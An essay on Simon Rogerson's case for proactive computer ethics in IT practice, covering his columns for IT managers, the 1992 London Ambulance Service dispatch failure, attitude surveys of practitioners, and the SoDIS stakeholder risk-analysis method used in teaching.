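# Simon Rogerson's case for practical, proactive computer ethics in professional practice

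## From failed IT projects to a case for practical ethics, 1972 to 1997

Simon Rogerson is a British academic and former computing manager who became Europe's first professor of computer ethics in 1998, at De Montfort University in Leicester. Computer ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people make and use computer systems. Many of its early academic writers were philosophers, but Rogerson had worked among the people who specify, build, buy and run systems. Since the mid-1990s he has argued that ethics belongs in their ordinary work, while a system is still being planned. He thinks it does little good as a philosophical specialism or as a check afterwards.

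Rogerson graduated in computational science from the University of Dundee in 1972 and joined Thorn Lighting as a programmer that year. By 1976 he was a senior systems analyst. He then managed technical systems at Thorn EMI and, from 1981, its computer services, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). In 1983 he became a senior lecturer at Leicester Polytechnic, which later became De Montfort University. He continued to work on projects as a consultant, including a production management system for Scott Bader and a patient records system for Leicestershire Health Authority. He did not begin researching ethics until 1994.

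Rogerson came to computer ethics through his experience of failed IT projects. In a 2009 interview for the *Making A Difference Award (2005)*, given by the ACM's special interest group on computers and society, he recalled that the polytechnic had hired him to give students "a sense of IT reality". In industry he had known little success and a great deal of failure, and he thought his record was typical of the time. By the early 1990s he had decided that the problem was how narrowly IT people looked at the systems they were developing. While looking for a broader approach, he found the writings of the American philosopher Deborah Johnson.

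The field Rogerson had found was young, mostly American, and undecided about its subject. *Computer Ethics and Professional Responsibility*, a textbook (Bynum and Rogerson, 2003), explains the rival definitions. Walter Maner, who made the name "computer ethics" known in the late 1970s, used it to mean the study of moral problems that computers create, transform or make worse. Johnson's 1985 textbook treated most of these as new versions of old problems, to be addressed with established utilitarian theories, which judge acts by their consequences, and Kantian ones, which judge them by duty. James Moor wrote in the same year of "policy vacuums", which arise when computers let people do things that no rule covers. Often people must clarify the concepts involved before they can write a rule. In the early 1990s, Donald Gotterbarn wanted to narrow the subject to the professional ethics of the people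 who build systems. His version is closest to Rogerson's, and the two men later devised the Software Development Impact Statement (SoDIS), a method for finding a project's risks to everyone it affects.

In 1995 Rogerson launched the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR) at De Montfort and began ETHIcol, a column for IT managers. That March the centre hosted ETHICOMP95, the first of a series of conferences on the social and ethical effects of computing, which he directed with the American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum. Scholars came from 14 countries, and the second conference, in Madrid in November 1996, drew more than 300 people from 20 countries. Rogerson (1997), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, attributed the growth of European interest partly to the European Union's plans for an "information society" and to national initiatives, and partly to "several major information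 systems disasters".

### The argument from failure

Rogerson did not set out his early argument in numbered form, but its parts fit together like this:

1. Many computer systems fail. Either nobody manages to finish them or they do not do what their users need.
2. A large part of the reason is that practitioners judge a project by too few considerations and listen to too few people.
3. Systems also affect people outside the contract between supplier and customer.
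4. Practitioners should therefore examine the ethical and social effects of a system explicitly, during the work of planning and building it.

To judge how often projects fail, Rogerson at first relied on his own experience, which was honest but thin evidence. Rahanu, Davies and Rogerson went a little further in *Ethical Analysis of Software Failure Cases*, which examined ten failed systems and identified the professional duties that are often neglected when projects fail. But the paper had no matching set of successful projects, so one cannot tell whether their managers neglected the same duties. Other writers also attribute failure to a wider range of causes. *Projects from Hell*, a paper on the ethics of IT project planning, lists ten reasons why projects fail. Two are inattention to stakeholders and inattention to ethical implications, and the others include poor estimating, unfamiliar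 technology and a lack of technical skill.

The claim about narrowness has better support. Rogerson took it up in "Software Project Management Ethics", a chapter in the collection edited by Pitt, Myers and Hall (1997), where he asked whether standard project management practice caters for ethical issues at all. A related CCSR paper, reproduced in part in *Ethical and Programmed concerns*, a course handout from Rohini College of Engineering and Technology, gives more of the reasoning. Traditional project management starts from the customer's stated needs. Even when those needs conflict (the extra code that makes a system easy to use can make it hard to modify), only the developer and the customer are involved in balancing them. The paper cites research by Farbey, Land and Targett, who studied how organisations evaluated their IT investments and called the range of things and people considered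 "disappointingly narrow". Apart from vendors, everyone who took part in the evaluations worked inside the organisation. The paper also cites the project management writer O'Connell's view that most projects succeed or fail because of decisions made during planning. If that is right, a project team that leaves ethics until delivery considers it only after the important choices have been made, which is why Rogerson uses the word "proactive".

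Rogerson gave more prominence to people outside the contract when he wrote for a general audience. In *Cyberspace*, an article for *Times Higher Education*, Rogerson and Bynum (1995) called the computer revolution "fundamentally social and ethical" and warned of a widening gap between those who have information and those who do not. They divided the work needed into three parts. In "ethical development", professionals work with clients and users to identify, debate and resolve the dilemmas in a proposed system. "Ethical technology" means scrutinising each technical advance before applying it, much as a drug company weighs the benefits and dangers of a new medicine. "Ethical application" covers strategy and public policy, including unemployment and the exclusion of the poor from networks.

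The comparison with medicine leaves out regulation. Drug companies are careful partly because regulators can refuse them a licence, but in 1995 no regulator had that power over the builder of an ordinary business system. Rogerson later argued that law lags behind technology in any case. He appealed to the conscience and training of professionals, and to governments and citizens, because he and Bynum thought the matter too important to leave to technologists.

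In his 1997 introduction to three papers from the Madrid conference, Rogerson wrote that social and ethical issues had to be considered explicitly, including which issues to consider and how. He argued that only then would systems be socially acceptable by design, rather than by accident as was often the case. In one of the papers, Duncan Langford proposed making such consideration part of the technical design cycle. In another, Daniel Salber called for a practitioner's handbook of ethics.

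Rogerson's argument starts from failed projects, but its conclusion also covers systems that do exactly what their owners want and harm people who were never consulted. This step needs scrutiny because managers have different reasons to prevent the two problems. When a system fails because its builders overlooked the people who would have to use it, the owner suffers, so managers have a selfish reason to prevent the failure. Preventing harm to other people calls for a moral reason, because that harm may not affect the owner.

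### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

In the textbook by Bynum and Rogerson, a case for students to analyse immediately follows Rogerson's chapter on the ethics of project management. The case is the London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system, which broke down on 26 and 27 October 1992 and again on 4 November. Three outsiders investigated, and their findings are in South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

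The service carried more than 5,000 patients a day across some 600 square miles. Its control room had run on paper. An assistant wrote down each emergency call, a conveyor belt took the form to colleagues who chose an ambulance, and someone telephoned or radioed the crew. The new system would track vehicles automatically and propose the best ambulance, which in most cases the assistant who took the call would dispatch. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, the service switched all of London to the new system at once, with no paper backup.

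The software needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It received wrong information because of radio blackspots, overloaded channels and faulty equipment, and because crews pressed the wrong buttons or took a different vehicle from the one allocated. Management had rearranged the control room, and staff could no longer easily spot and correct mistakes. The system sent several ambulances to one incident, or failed to send the nearest one. Error messages piled up, slowed everything down and scrolled off the screens. Callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes. Newspapers and broadcasters ran stories of deaths, but no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused one.

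The inquiry team's evidence suggests that a wider view would have exposed a fair amount of this. Ambulance crews had little part in writing the specification and little say over the new way of working, although the whole scheme depended on their pressing the right buttons in the right order. Anyone who had spent a few shifts with them would have learned that crews swapped vehicles and that stations liked to choose which ambulance to send. Managers knew about the stations' habit but expected the computer to end it, a belief the inquiry team called "misguided or naive". Crews also resented being sent further and further from base. There is a little direct evidence that asking people worked, since the project had to change the design and position of the data terminals in the vehicles after consulting ambulance staff.

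However, consultation did not depend entirely on management. The project team had invited union representatives to take part in the specification, but the unions were at first unwilling.

Other faults were ordinary failures of management. The health authority's rules favoured the lowest tender, and the winning bid of £937,463 was about £700,000 below the next suitable bid. It priced the dispatch software at only £35,000. The small software house that led the contract had built administrative systems for emergency services, but never a dispatch system. A reference casting doubt on the company's ability to deliver on time arrived four days before the Board approved the purchase, but nobody told the Board. The project had no full-time manager and no independent quality assurance. When the system went live, 81 reported problems were still open, two of them in a category that the service defined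 as severe.

The crash of 4 November had an even more mundane cause. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time the system sent out a vehicle, and after three weeks there was none left. The backup server did not take over because nobody had tested it with the printers that the service had added as a stopgap. Thinking more about stakeholders would not have found the bug, and the inquiry team doubted that conventional testing would have either.

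The October breakdown supports Rogerson's argument better than the November one. In October, according to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry, the computer "did what it had been designed to do", but the design was fatally flawed. The worst flaws were assumptions about how people behave and how good their information would be. However, the inquiry team also thought it unlikely that the system, unfinished and unstable as it was, could have succeeded in October even with the best industrial relations. In November a programming error alone brought the system down. Don Page, who led the inquiry, gave a radio interview on the day of publication. The interview's catalogue entry, Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), lists his criticisms as the timescale, the lack of training, and managers' failure to listen to staff. The last of these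 directly supports Rogerson's argument, though the first does not obviously do so.

Narrow vision is not a full explanation, because many people had foreseen the trouble. Consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for an off-the-shelf package. Most of the prospective suppliers had questioned the deadline and learned that it was not negotiable. In June 1991 the project group itself noted in its minutes that six months was well short of the usual 18. A review in March 1992 stressed the need to test the communications under full load, but the review never reached the Board. These people lacked the power to stop the project, and the inquiry team found that many staff believed they could not challenge deadlines from the top.

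Managers' concern for the public, who were outside the contract, helped to set the impossible timetable. They were in a hurry because response times were dreadful and the health authority, MPs, patients and the press were all demanding improvement. A wider view would have had to weigh the risk that a rushed system posed to those same patients against the harm of waiting.

The inquiry team hardly needed ethical terms to recommend consultation, training, testing and introduction by stages, which any competent project management textbook would also recommend. Rogerson's approach adds a reason to consult crews and think about patients even when doing so does not help the project. The London case cannot be used to test that addition, because the project both neglected the crews and failed.

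### Philosophy or practice

Computer ethicists already disagreed about whether philosophers were needed to supply such a reason. The case for theory is stronger than practical people tend to admit. A project manager who follows Rogerson's advice and considers everyone a system affects will have a longer list of claims but no way to rank them. In London, crews stood to lose discretion and finish shifts far from home, while patients stood to get help minutes sooner. Consultation can reveal both effects, but deciding how many minutes justify how much disruption requires some view about fairness and welfare. Moor's conceptual muddles create the same need for theory earlier in a project, because people who disagree about what privacy or ownership means in a new setting cannot write a sensible requirement to protect it.

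Rogerson and Bynum reported that Krystyna Gorniak, a philosopher at Southern Connecticut State University, went much further, calling computer ethics the most important theoretical development in ethics since the Enlightenment. Gorniak argued that Bentham and Kant had built their systems in response to a world transformed by printing and industry, and that computing would lead to another theory on that scale. On this view, theorists who considered only the needs of software projects would miss the more important development.

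Rogerson accepted much of this in his ACM Computers & Society interview. He called the exploration of conceptual foundations essential, provided it helped technology to benefit everyone and do no harm, and he warned against treating the subject as a vehicle for "exercising and exhibiting our intellectual cleverness". He described views in the field as ranging from "philosophical-only" to broadly interdisciplinary, and put himself firmly at the interdisciplinary end. He argued that the field must be interdisciplinary because people live in an interdisciplinary world and meet problems that require several kinds of knowledge.

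That inference is weak as it stands. Chemists and economists study the same untidy world and have successful disciplines of their own. It is also unclear how anyone could know in advance which conceptual work will help. His better argument is about whether the philosophical literature reaches practitioners. He had just taught a summer school in Gdansk to master's students who all worked full time in the industry, and many of them told him they had never considered that their work might harm people or the environment, but would from now on. What students tell a teacher at the end of a course is poor evidence of what they do afterwards, but it is reasonable evidence that the literature had not reached them.

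Frances Bell and Alison Adam of the University of Salford found the same gap. In *Whatever Happened to Information Systems Ethics?*, they looked back over the twenty years since a 1984 conference in Manchester and concluded that computer ethics had developed almost separately from information systems, the discipline that studies how organisations develop and use computing. None of the research commentaries that a leading journal, *Information Systems Research*, had published since January 2000 mentioned ethics, and writers on computer ethics rarely referred to mainstream work on information systems. This was odd, as both groups wanted to join theory to practice, and information systems researchers had been promoting user participation since the 1980s. Because of the split, students were taught ethics as a separate module, and some could not see what it had to do with their work.

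This supports Rogerson's diagnosis, but Bell and Adam were almost as critical of the usual practical remedies. They doubted that codes of ethics and step-by-step decision methods capture much of moral life, a good part of which involves no decision. One survey they cite found no significant difference in the ethical values it examined between business students who had taken an ethics course and those who had not. They also objected that decision methods assume professionals are free to choose, when their place in the hierarchy may leave them little choice. The ambulance service's systems manager, who helped to select the supplier, had no professional background in IT and knew that the new chief executive meant to replace him. He seems unlikely to have halted the purchase on ethical grounds, whatever training he had received. Bell and Adam knew of very few attempts to build ethical analysis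 into the methods that developers use. They examined two closely, one of them by Rogerson and colleagues in 2000, and neither team had first chosen an ethical method and then tried it in practice.

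## Columns for IT managers, advice to executives and surveys, 1995 to 2012

To try to reach practitioners, Rogerson wrote a column, ETHIcol, in a journal they already read, that of the Institute for the Management of Information Systems (IMIS), a British professional body formerly called IDPM. He was writing for fellow members, having joined the institute in 1986, founded its East Midlands branch and sat on its Council. He chaired the Council from 2009 until 2013, when IMIS merged into BCS, the larger British computing society.

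### ETHIcol

Rogerson's curriculum vitae lists about 90 columns. The first, "Computer ethics", took up one page in 1995, and the last, "Ethics of ICT", appeared in September 2012. From 1997 to 2009 he rarely missed an issue, which meant a column roughly every two months. Then the journal became a quarterly and he wrote less often, with three columns in 2010, two in 2011 and one in 2012. A selection of titles gives an idea of the range:

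| Subject | Columns |
|---|---|
| Personal data and surveillance | "Data matching" (March 1997), "Surveillance" (June 1998), "Smart CCTV" (February 2002), "Identity and DNA" (October 2008) |
| Citizens and government | "The Human Rights Act" (December 2000), "Electronic voting" (June 2002), "Entitlement cards" (April 2003) |
| Health | "Electronic patient records" (October 2000), "Healthcare websites" (October 2001) |
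| Life and trade online | "Electronic commerce" (November 1998), "Online auction sites" (February 2003), "Ethics of the blogosphere" (October 2006) |
| Companies and managers | "Making BPR a success" (May 1996), "Corporate issues" (May 1998), "An ethical perspective for ICT managers" (June 1999), "Ethical leadership" (August 2007), "Ethics and ICT governance" (June 2008), "Responsibilities in product creation" (March 2011) |
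| The profession | "Training for ethics" (February 1996), "Women in IT" (December 1997), "Ethical dilemmas" (April 2009) |

BPR, or business process re-engineering, was a 1990s fashion for redesigning a company's work from scratch, usually around new computer systems.

Rogerson often wrote the column with others. He and Donald Gotterbarn wrote one on ethical risk management in 2005. Several co-authors were his doctoral students, and their columns brought academic research to managers who were unlikely to read a thesis. One of these students, Wu, wrote with him about the computerised management of household registration in China, and another, Howley, about the role of information systems staff in protecting privacy.

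Readers could do much more about some of the columns' subjects than others. An IT manager can set a policy on staff email, the subject of a column in February 2000, but has little more say than any other voter over whether the government issues entitlement cards, unless the manager works on the scheme. The range of subjects follows from Rogerson's view that practitioners have duties to society as well as to their employers, and it means that a good part of the series dealt with decisions most of its readers would never make.

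Timing was another difficulty for Rogerson, who wanted ethics to come first. By the time he wrote a column on Y2K in April 1999, programmers had long ago chosen to store years as two digits, and managers could only repair the damage before 2000. He felt strongly about the matter, and that February he had proposed the motion at a BCS branch debate in Dundee that the IT industry was acting irresponsibly over it. Electronic voting suited his approach better, because ministers could still decide against it when the British government funded research by Rogerson and colleagues on its implementation in 2001 and 2002.

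Rogerson (2023) collected many of the columns, along with some of his later articles, in *Ethical Digital Technology in Practice*. He placed 31 pieces under "Systems and Applications" and 18 under "Practice and Method". By his own sorting, he wrote more often about particular technologies than about how practitioners should work, although his case for practical ethics depends mainly on how they work.

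Nobody seems to have measured how the columns affected their readers. Rogerson's research centre also put them on its website, which recorded about 2.1 million hits in the year to April 2003. That suggests an audience well beyond IMIS, but each hit is a request for a file, and opening one page can generate a dozen.

Rogerson gave the general reasoning behind this work in an article in The Independent in September 2000. He observed that ethical issues often get attention because the public has become worried, and that professional organisations and companies had issued codes of ethics partly in response. He thought more would be at stake as the technology developed. Law and regulation might act as a safeguard, but he put more weight on whether people were willing to use computing sensitively. If that is right, a column that tries to change managers' attitudes is worthwhile, though it will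 achieve much less if managers are already willing and something else stops them.

### Advice to company leaders

The people who doubted the London ambulance timetable had no power to change it, which is a reason to take the argument to those who approve budgets and deadlines. Rogerson began doing this in 1995 with a paper called "A business agenda for computer ethics" at a business ethics conference. Two years later he edited a special feature on information ethics for the journal *Business Ethics: A European Review*. In the introduction, he described information ethics as a separate area that complements business ethics. He argued that the adaptability of information technology brings many risks as well as benefits, so its social and ethical implications need special attention.

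The Institute of Business Ethics, a London body that promotes ethical standards in companies, funded Rogerson's research on corporate computer ethics. In 1998 it published his guide *Ethical aspects of information technology: issues for senior executives*. Few other works have approached computer ethics from the company's side, and most of the field's practical writing, including the codes, addressed individual professionals. The guide put responsibility on executives, who could commission or stop a system even if they couldn't read its code.

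Twelve years later, the Institute of Business Ethics returned to the subject for a somewhat different audience. *Ethics in the Provision and Use of IT for Business* (2010) offers guidance to managers in any business function who are thinking of using IT for a business purpose. Its introduction expressly excludes computer ethics as an academic field and states that the 2010 publication is not intended as a handbook for IT professionals. The projects it covers are mostly business projects with some IT in them.

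The 2010 report gives three groups of reasons why IT causes ethical trouble in companies:

- **It is complex.** Business people may not understand what they are buying, and suppliers can exploit this. Once software hides a working procedure, staff may no longer be able to see how it operates. Managers may also think of computers as morally neutral and so overlook the choices that technical staff make for them, for example about who is accountable for the way people use a system.
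- **It brings change.** A new system disrupts routines and puts people under pressure to cut corners, often before anyone has written guidance for the new situation. It can also rearrange the organisation in ways that some employees regard as unfair. A company that wants to get ahead of its competitors may use untested technology without considering its effects on people.
- **It is everywhere and hard to see.** When systems depend on each other, it can become unclear who is responsible for what. Users may be far from the people whose data they handle, and harm at a distance can seem unreal.

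The same introduction adds a point missing from Rogerson's early argument, that expecting a project to fail can make people behave worse. Everyone in business has read about late and overspent IT projects, so customers and suppliers start a new one expecting trouble. The perceived risk can bring their priorities into conflict and lead them to compromise their standards. The link between ethics and failure may therefore run in both directions.

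All of these mechanisms are plausible, and several fit the London case. But the Institute says only that they may happen and does not estimate how often.

A more serious limitation of the standard of good conduct is that a company can meet it and still harm outsiders to whom it has promised nothing. The Institute of Business Ethics wants managers to use IT in line with the values their own organisation has adopted, so a company that has promised its customers privacy must think about privacy when it buys a database. Rogerson argues that executives should consider everyone a system affects, whatever the company has promised. This is more demanding, and it is harder to persuade executives to accept it because it gives them duties they never agreed to.

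Rogerson (2010), in *A Review of Information Ethics*, divided the audience in another way, discussing what the subject offers in practice to strategists, developers and implementers. He took privacy, property and crime as the main issues. Separating the three groups is useful because they control different things. A strategist can decide against a system altogether, whereas an implementer usually starts work on it after the money has been spent.

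### The business case

Rogerson told executives that ethics saves money, an argument that may persuade even those who feel no moral duty to outsiders. In February 1996, *Computer Weekly* ran a version of the claim in an article headed "Ethics can be key to project success". The boldest version appeared in April 2006, when Out-Law, a legal news service, previewed his speech to a conference of the Hong Kong Institution of Engineers under the headline "Ethics can speed IT development, says professor".

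Rogerson himself was more cautious in the article. He said computing was still associated with failure, poor quality and overspending. In his view, most organisations did not adequately consider ethical and social issues, so whether their systems were acceptable was a matter of chance. He argued that using ethics explicitly would make acceptable systems more likely "by design rather than by luck". He concluded that the people responsible for IT should give ethical and social issues the same weight as technological and economic ones.

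None of this mentions speed, and Out-Law reported no figures for time, cost or quality from any project that had used ethical analysis. The evidence is a general observation that projects go wrong and an argument about why. The argument had changed little in six years. Rogerson had given a talk called "Ethical Computing: by luck or by design" in September 2000, and his 2006 remark to the press about law as a safeguard repeated almost word for word one he had made in The Independent.

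The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous. If an acceptable system is one that treats people properly, it is unsurprising that thinking about how to treat people makes one more likely, and an executive who cares only about cost learns nothing from the claim. If it means a system that arrives on time and that customers will pay for, the claim is interesting and needs evidence. Someone would have to compare similar projects with and without ethical analysis, measuring the time until users had accepted the system and the repairs were over, since the promised saving comes from avoiding rework.

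A saving of that kind is quite possible, since asking ambulance crews about their habits costs less than discovering them when the control room collapses. But a responsible project in London would have taken longer. The most useful ethical advice was to postpone the deadline, whereas an executive who had read only the headline would have expected ethics to help meet it.

The business case is also too narrow to support Rogerson's conclusion. Equal regard would require a company, at least sometimes, to keep considering ethics after doing so had stopped being profitable, and Rogerson needs his original moral argument to justify that. His later talks on the theme, given annually at Loughborough University between 2008 and 2010, had a more modest title, "reducing the risk of failure in systems development".

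### The "Is IT Ethical?" surveys

Rogerson and his colleagues also surveyed IMIS members about their views in 1998, 2000, 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2010. Mary Prior of De Montfort's computing ethics centre directed the series, called "Is IT Ethical?". Prior, Rogerson and Fairweather (2002) described the results of the first round in *The ethical attitudes of information systems professionals*. Rogerson and Prior reported each round to the members in ETHIcol, sometimes more than a year later.

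Respondents read short statements and marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each. The statements covered topics such as copying software, using an employer's computers for private work, and electronic surveillance of staff. The 2006 round, which ran into 2007, added other groups, including final-year students at a British university.

Onrec, a recruitment industry news site, reported that practitioners in one of the later survey rounds felt less able than before to refuse work they disagreed with. They were also more resigned to cutting software testing as deadlines shortened. They were more confident that data was safe from outsiders, but more worried about threats from inside their organisations. Prior thought the results showed a need for more guidance and support.

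These answers are hard to reconcile with Rogerson's view that willingness matters most. According to Onrec, the survey drew on people already committed to ethical practice, since IMIS set standards of conduct for its members. If even they felt unable to refuse work, the obstacle was probably commercial pressure and their place in the hierarchy, which a better attitude probably would not have removed. Bell and Adam had made much the same point about decision methods. However, people who think a lot about ethics may notice pressure that others take for granted, so the survey could have exaggerated how widespread the feeling was.

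The surveys cannot test the column's effect, even though the members who answered them were also its intended readers. There was no similar group of practitioners who did not receive ETHIcol, and deadlines, technology and the job market all changed between rounds. The membership also changed, and unless the same people answered each time, a shift in the totals may mean only that different people replied. Response rates matter too, because members interested in ethics are more likely to return a questionnaire about it.

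In *Exploring Motivations for Surprising views about Ethical Issues in Information Systems*, Prior, Rogerson and Fairweather acknowledged other weaknesses of the survey after the 2006 round. People may misread a statement or answer untruthfully. Short statements leave out details that a real decision would depend on, and a ticked box doesn't show why someone chose that answer. An odd result had prompted the paper: a considerable proportion of the British students seemed to approve of illegal software copying and of using an employer's computers for private profit.

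To find out why, the researchers gave new groups of students short stories to discuss online. In one, Abdul stays late to print notices for a youth sports club on his employer's equipment, while Jenny stays late at her firm to do paid freelance work to reduce her student debt. Friends of theirs use university computers for the same two purposes. The early replies included distinctions that the questionnaire could not have recorded, because students with different views might all tick "agree". Some students separated voluntary work from paid work. Others seemed to accept a research student's use of university machines for either purpose but thought it wrong to use an employer's without permission. A few sympathised with Jenny because of her debt.

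The discussions also had a weakness. All the students were taking modules related to computer ethics, and they were writing on a system that their tutors monitored. In a discussion about surveillance, one student reasonably asked who else could see the monitoring data, which gives reason to wonder how candid the others were.

Prior and Leigh later adapted the questionnaire for students at a British university. Nearly half thought it acceptable to make unauthorised copies of software for university work, and 67 per cent approved of using university facilities for their own non-profit activities. About 20 per cent did not care about the overall purpose of a development project so long as it gave them an interesting challenge, and another 25 per cent were indifferent. These last two figures are fairly direct evidence of the narrowness Rogerson complained of, though among students who had yet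 to start their careers.

Final-year students showed more ethical awareness than second-years on some questions. Most final-years had worked in industry for a year, and some may have taken an ethics module, so Prior and Leigh could not tell which had made the difference. They also compared separate groups of students at the same time, and the groups may have differed from the start.

Even honest answers from a representative sample would have recorded only attitudes, and the surveys did not check how respondents behaved at work. Somebody who strongly agrees that testing matters may still sign off an untested system. The surveys were also not wholly independent. IMIS paid £30,000 for the research between 2004 and 2010, and Rogerson was chairing its Council by the final round. This is not evidence of bias, and the finding that members cut testing under pressure did not reflect well on IMIS.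 Still, an outside team would have been better placed to ask whether the institute's own standards made any difference.

After BCS had absorbed IMIS, researchers for BCS's *Real Life Ethical Dilemmas* asked members in late 2018 to describe anonymously dilemmas that they or their organisations had faced. The replies included conflicts between profit and quality and questions about the public interest. Because members volunteered their stories, the replies cannot show how common such conflicts are, but unlike the agreement scales, they record situations in which somebody had to act.

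## Methods for design, project management and purchasing, 1996 to 2014

Prior had concluded from the IMIS surveys that practitioners needed more guidance. Rogerson spent nearly 20 years helping to devise methods that would provide it, often with professional bodies in Britain, the United States and Australia. He described five of these methods in *Preparing IT Professionals of the Future* (2014). He reasoned that computing people already rely on tools for design and development, so anyone who wants them to consider ethics at every step must build it into those tools or supply new ones that work alongside them.

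### SoDIS

The most elaborate of the five is the Software Development Impact Statement, which extends the risk analysis that many project managers already do. Gotterbarn presented it to a NASA workshop on software engineering in *Enhancing Risk Analysis Using Software Development Impact Statements* (2001). Gotterbarn and Rogerson later presented it to information systems researchers in *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development* (2005).

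In ordinary risk analysis, a manager lists events that could delay the project, push it over budget or stop the software working as specified. The manager then ranks them by "risk exposure":

risk exposure = probability of the event × its cost

In an invented example, a factory's new control system has a 50 per cent chance of arriving ten days late, and each day would cost the owner £3,000 in lost sales, so the exposure is 0.5 × £30,000, or £15,000. There is also a 2 per cent chance that a fault will release fumes over nearby houses, which the owner expects to cost £200,000 in fines and repairs, an exposure of £4,000. The delay therefore ranks first. The arithmetic is correct, but it includes only the owner's losses. If the owner expected to escape the fines, the fumes would rank even lower, although they would make the neighbours just as ill.

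In Weckert and Lucas's collection *Professionalism in the Information and Communication Technology Industry* (2013), Gotterbarn gave real examples of what this approach misses. One system for recording doses of children's medicine handled interactions between doses correctly but was awkward to use in an emergency, and medication errors followed. A project like that can still count as a success if it finishes on time, within budget and to specification.

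A team using SoDIS works through five steps:

1. List the stakeholders, including people who will neither pay for the system nor use it.
2. List the tasks in the draft project plan.
3. Take each task with each stakeholder in turn, and go through a set of questions about how doing the task might harm that person or group.
4. Record any concern, with possible remedies.
5. Change the task or add a new one to the plan, and check later that someone has done it.

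A program called SoDIS Project Auditor structures the work. Because the questions are about tasks, they can reveal harm done during the project, such as careless handling of customers' records in testing, as well as harm from the finished system. The team can start as soon as it has a draft plan, when changes are still easy to make. Gotterbarn fitted the method into a version of the spiral model of development, in which a team repeats a cycle of planning, risk analysis, building and review. The team can repeat the SoDIS analysis in each cycle.

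### The PRO-CHEM exercise

Rogerson taught SoDIS to computing undergraduates using a case study about Chemco, a fictitious company that makes polyester resins and similar products at four sites. Chemco is about to build a fifth plant, in Midtown, and run it with a new production control system, PRO-CHEM. Up to 16 students worked on the case over several weeks, in teams of three or four. The students identified the stakeholders together, and each team then analysed a share of them with Project Auditor. Finally, the students had to condense a mass of detail into a presentation for Chemco's board, assuming that many directors would know little about computing.

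The entries below are invented, to illustrate what a team might record:

| Task | Stakeholder | Concern | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the levels at which alarms sound | Night-shift operators | Constant false alarms teach people to ignore real ones | Let operators try the alarms in a simulation first |
| Write the procedure for a leak | Midtown residents | The warning reaches the control room and nobody else | Agree with the fire brigade who will warn the neighbours |
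| Copy recipes from the existing plants | Firms that buy the resin | A copying error weakens a product without anyone noticing | Have a chemist compare the first batches with older samples |
| Design the log of operators' actions | Operators | Managers use a safety record to time individual workers | Limit who may read the log, and for what purpose |

A good safety engineer would probably raise the first two concerns without SoDIS. The last is easier to miss because the log would be working as its owner wanted.

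The main practical objection to the method is the time it takes, because every set question is asked for each combination of stakeholder and task. With ten set questions, for example, four stakeholders and four tasks produce 160 questions, which a team could get through in an afternoon. Twenty stakeholders and 60 tasks, which is not a huge project, produce 12,000. At a minute each, those would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and 600 hours of labour if three people discuss every question.

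Each extra stakeholder in the larger project adds another 600 questions, so a team short of time has a reason to leave out the people least connected to the project, whom the method is supposed to bring in. Dividing up the stakeholders, as Rogerson's students did, gets the work finished sooner but doesn't reduce it. Combining the 60 tasks into 12 larger ones would cut the total to 2,400 questions, but a task as broad as "build the control system" wouldn't prompt anyone to think about alarm levels.

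Many pairings take only seconds to assess because the answer is plainly no, but someone who has just answered no 300 times is less likely to notice an exception. Rogerson valued the exercise partly for the arguments it provoked when students found that they disagreed about what was acceptable. A busy practitioner completing it alone would miss those arguments.

Gotterbarn and Rogerson answer the complaint about time by arguing that narrow risk analysis costs more in the end because it leads to failed systems. Whether they are right depends on how SoDIS has performed in real projects.

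### SoDIS outside the classroom

Gotterbarn and Rogerson reported that teams had applied SoDIS to projects in different fields on several continents. They took its successes as strong evidence that narrow objectives are a root cause of project failure. The successes alone are not enough to establish this, because teams that adopt SoDIS also spend many extra hours reviewing their plans, and the extra review might have helped regardless of which questions they asked.

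Gotterbarn, Clear and colleagues (2006), in *Developing Software in Bicultural Context*, examined a SoDIS inspection of a New Zealand project to design software for Maori culture. They explored tensions between a Maori worldview and the values built into SoDIS, and drew lessons about how to avoid colonisation in bicultural work. Such tensions might arise because SoDIS has separate entries for each stakeholder. These suit people who think of themselves as individuals with distinct interests, but may suit a community that thinks in terms of kinship and ancestry much less well. Adding Maori users to the list of stakeholders would not solve this, since the difficulty lies partly in the inspection's questions.

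PISO, a different method, also relied on organisations to involve the right stakeholders. *Improving Software for Society* reports that research on PISO found it crucial to identify them accurately before the analysis, and in October 2005 its developers added an early step for this. Gotterbarn proposed starting with a wide list that includes users' families, communities, social institutions, the natural environment and the developers' own colleagues. This should stop a team from forgetting whole categories of stakeholders, but it doesn't tell the team when to stop adding them. It is also no substitute for meeting them, since the designers of the London ambulance system could have listed "crews" and still not known that crews swapped vehicles.

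SoDIS attracted interest beyond its inventors' own courses. *Using SoDIS as a Risk Analysis Process* (Gotterbarn and Clear, 2004) described a research programme, SEPIA, that aimed to spread the method in industry and education. Most of what Rogerson wrote about its use in 2014 still concerned teaching.

### Buying a system

In a purchase, customer and supplier have separate plans, and neither can change the other's. In *Extending the SoDIS Process*, Szejko and Ryba therefore divided SoDIS into a customer part and a supplier part. Each side lists its own stakeholders, analyses its own risks and revises its own tasks through planning, negotiation, development and deployment. Szejko and Ryba also wrote a prototype program for this, though it could not yet schedule the resulting tasks. The division would have been useful in London, where the customer set the fatal deadline and no supplier could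 have removed it by improving its own plan.

Rogerson gave students a simpler approach to purchasing, based on his distinction between process and product. Process is how practitioners behave while they research, build and deliver a system. Its standard is virtue in Aristotle's sense, which means doing the right thing for the right motive. Product is what the finished system does to people, society and the environment, which Rogerson suggested judging by Kantian or utilitarian principles.

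Students worked from a real invitation to tender, the document in which an organisation describes the system it wants and asks suppliers to bid. Many such invitations are public. Small teams read the specification, discussed the ethical issues it might raise, sorted them into process issues and product issues, and filled in a checklist. They then described the system and its issues to the whole class, and the tutor drew out themes from ethical theory.

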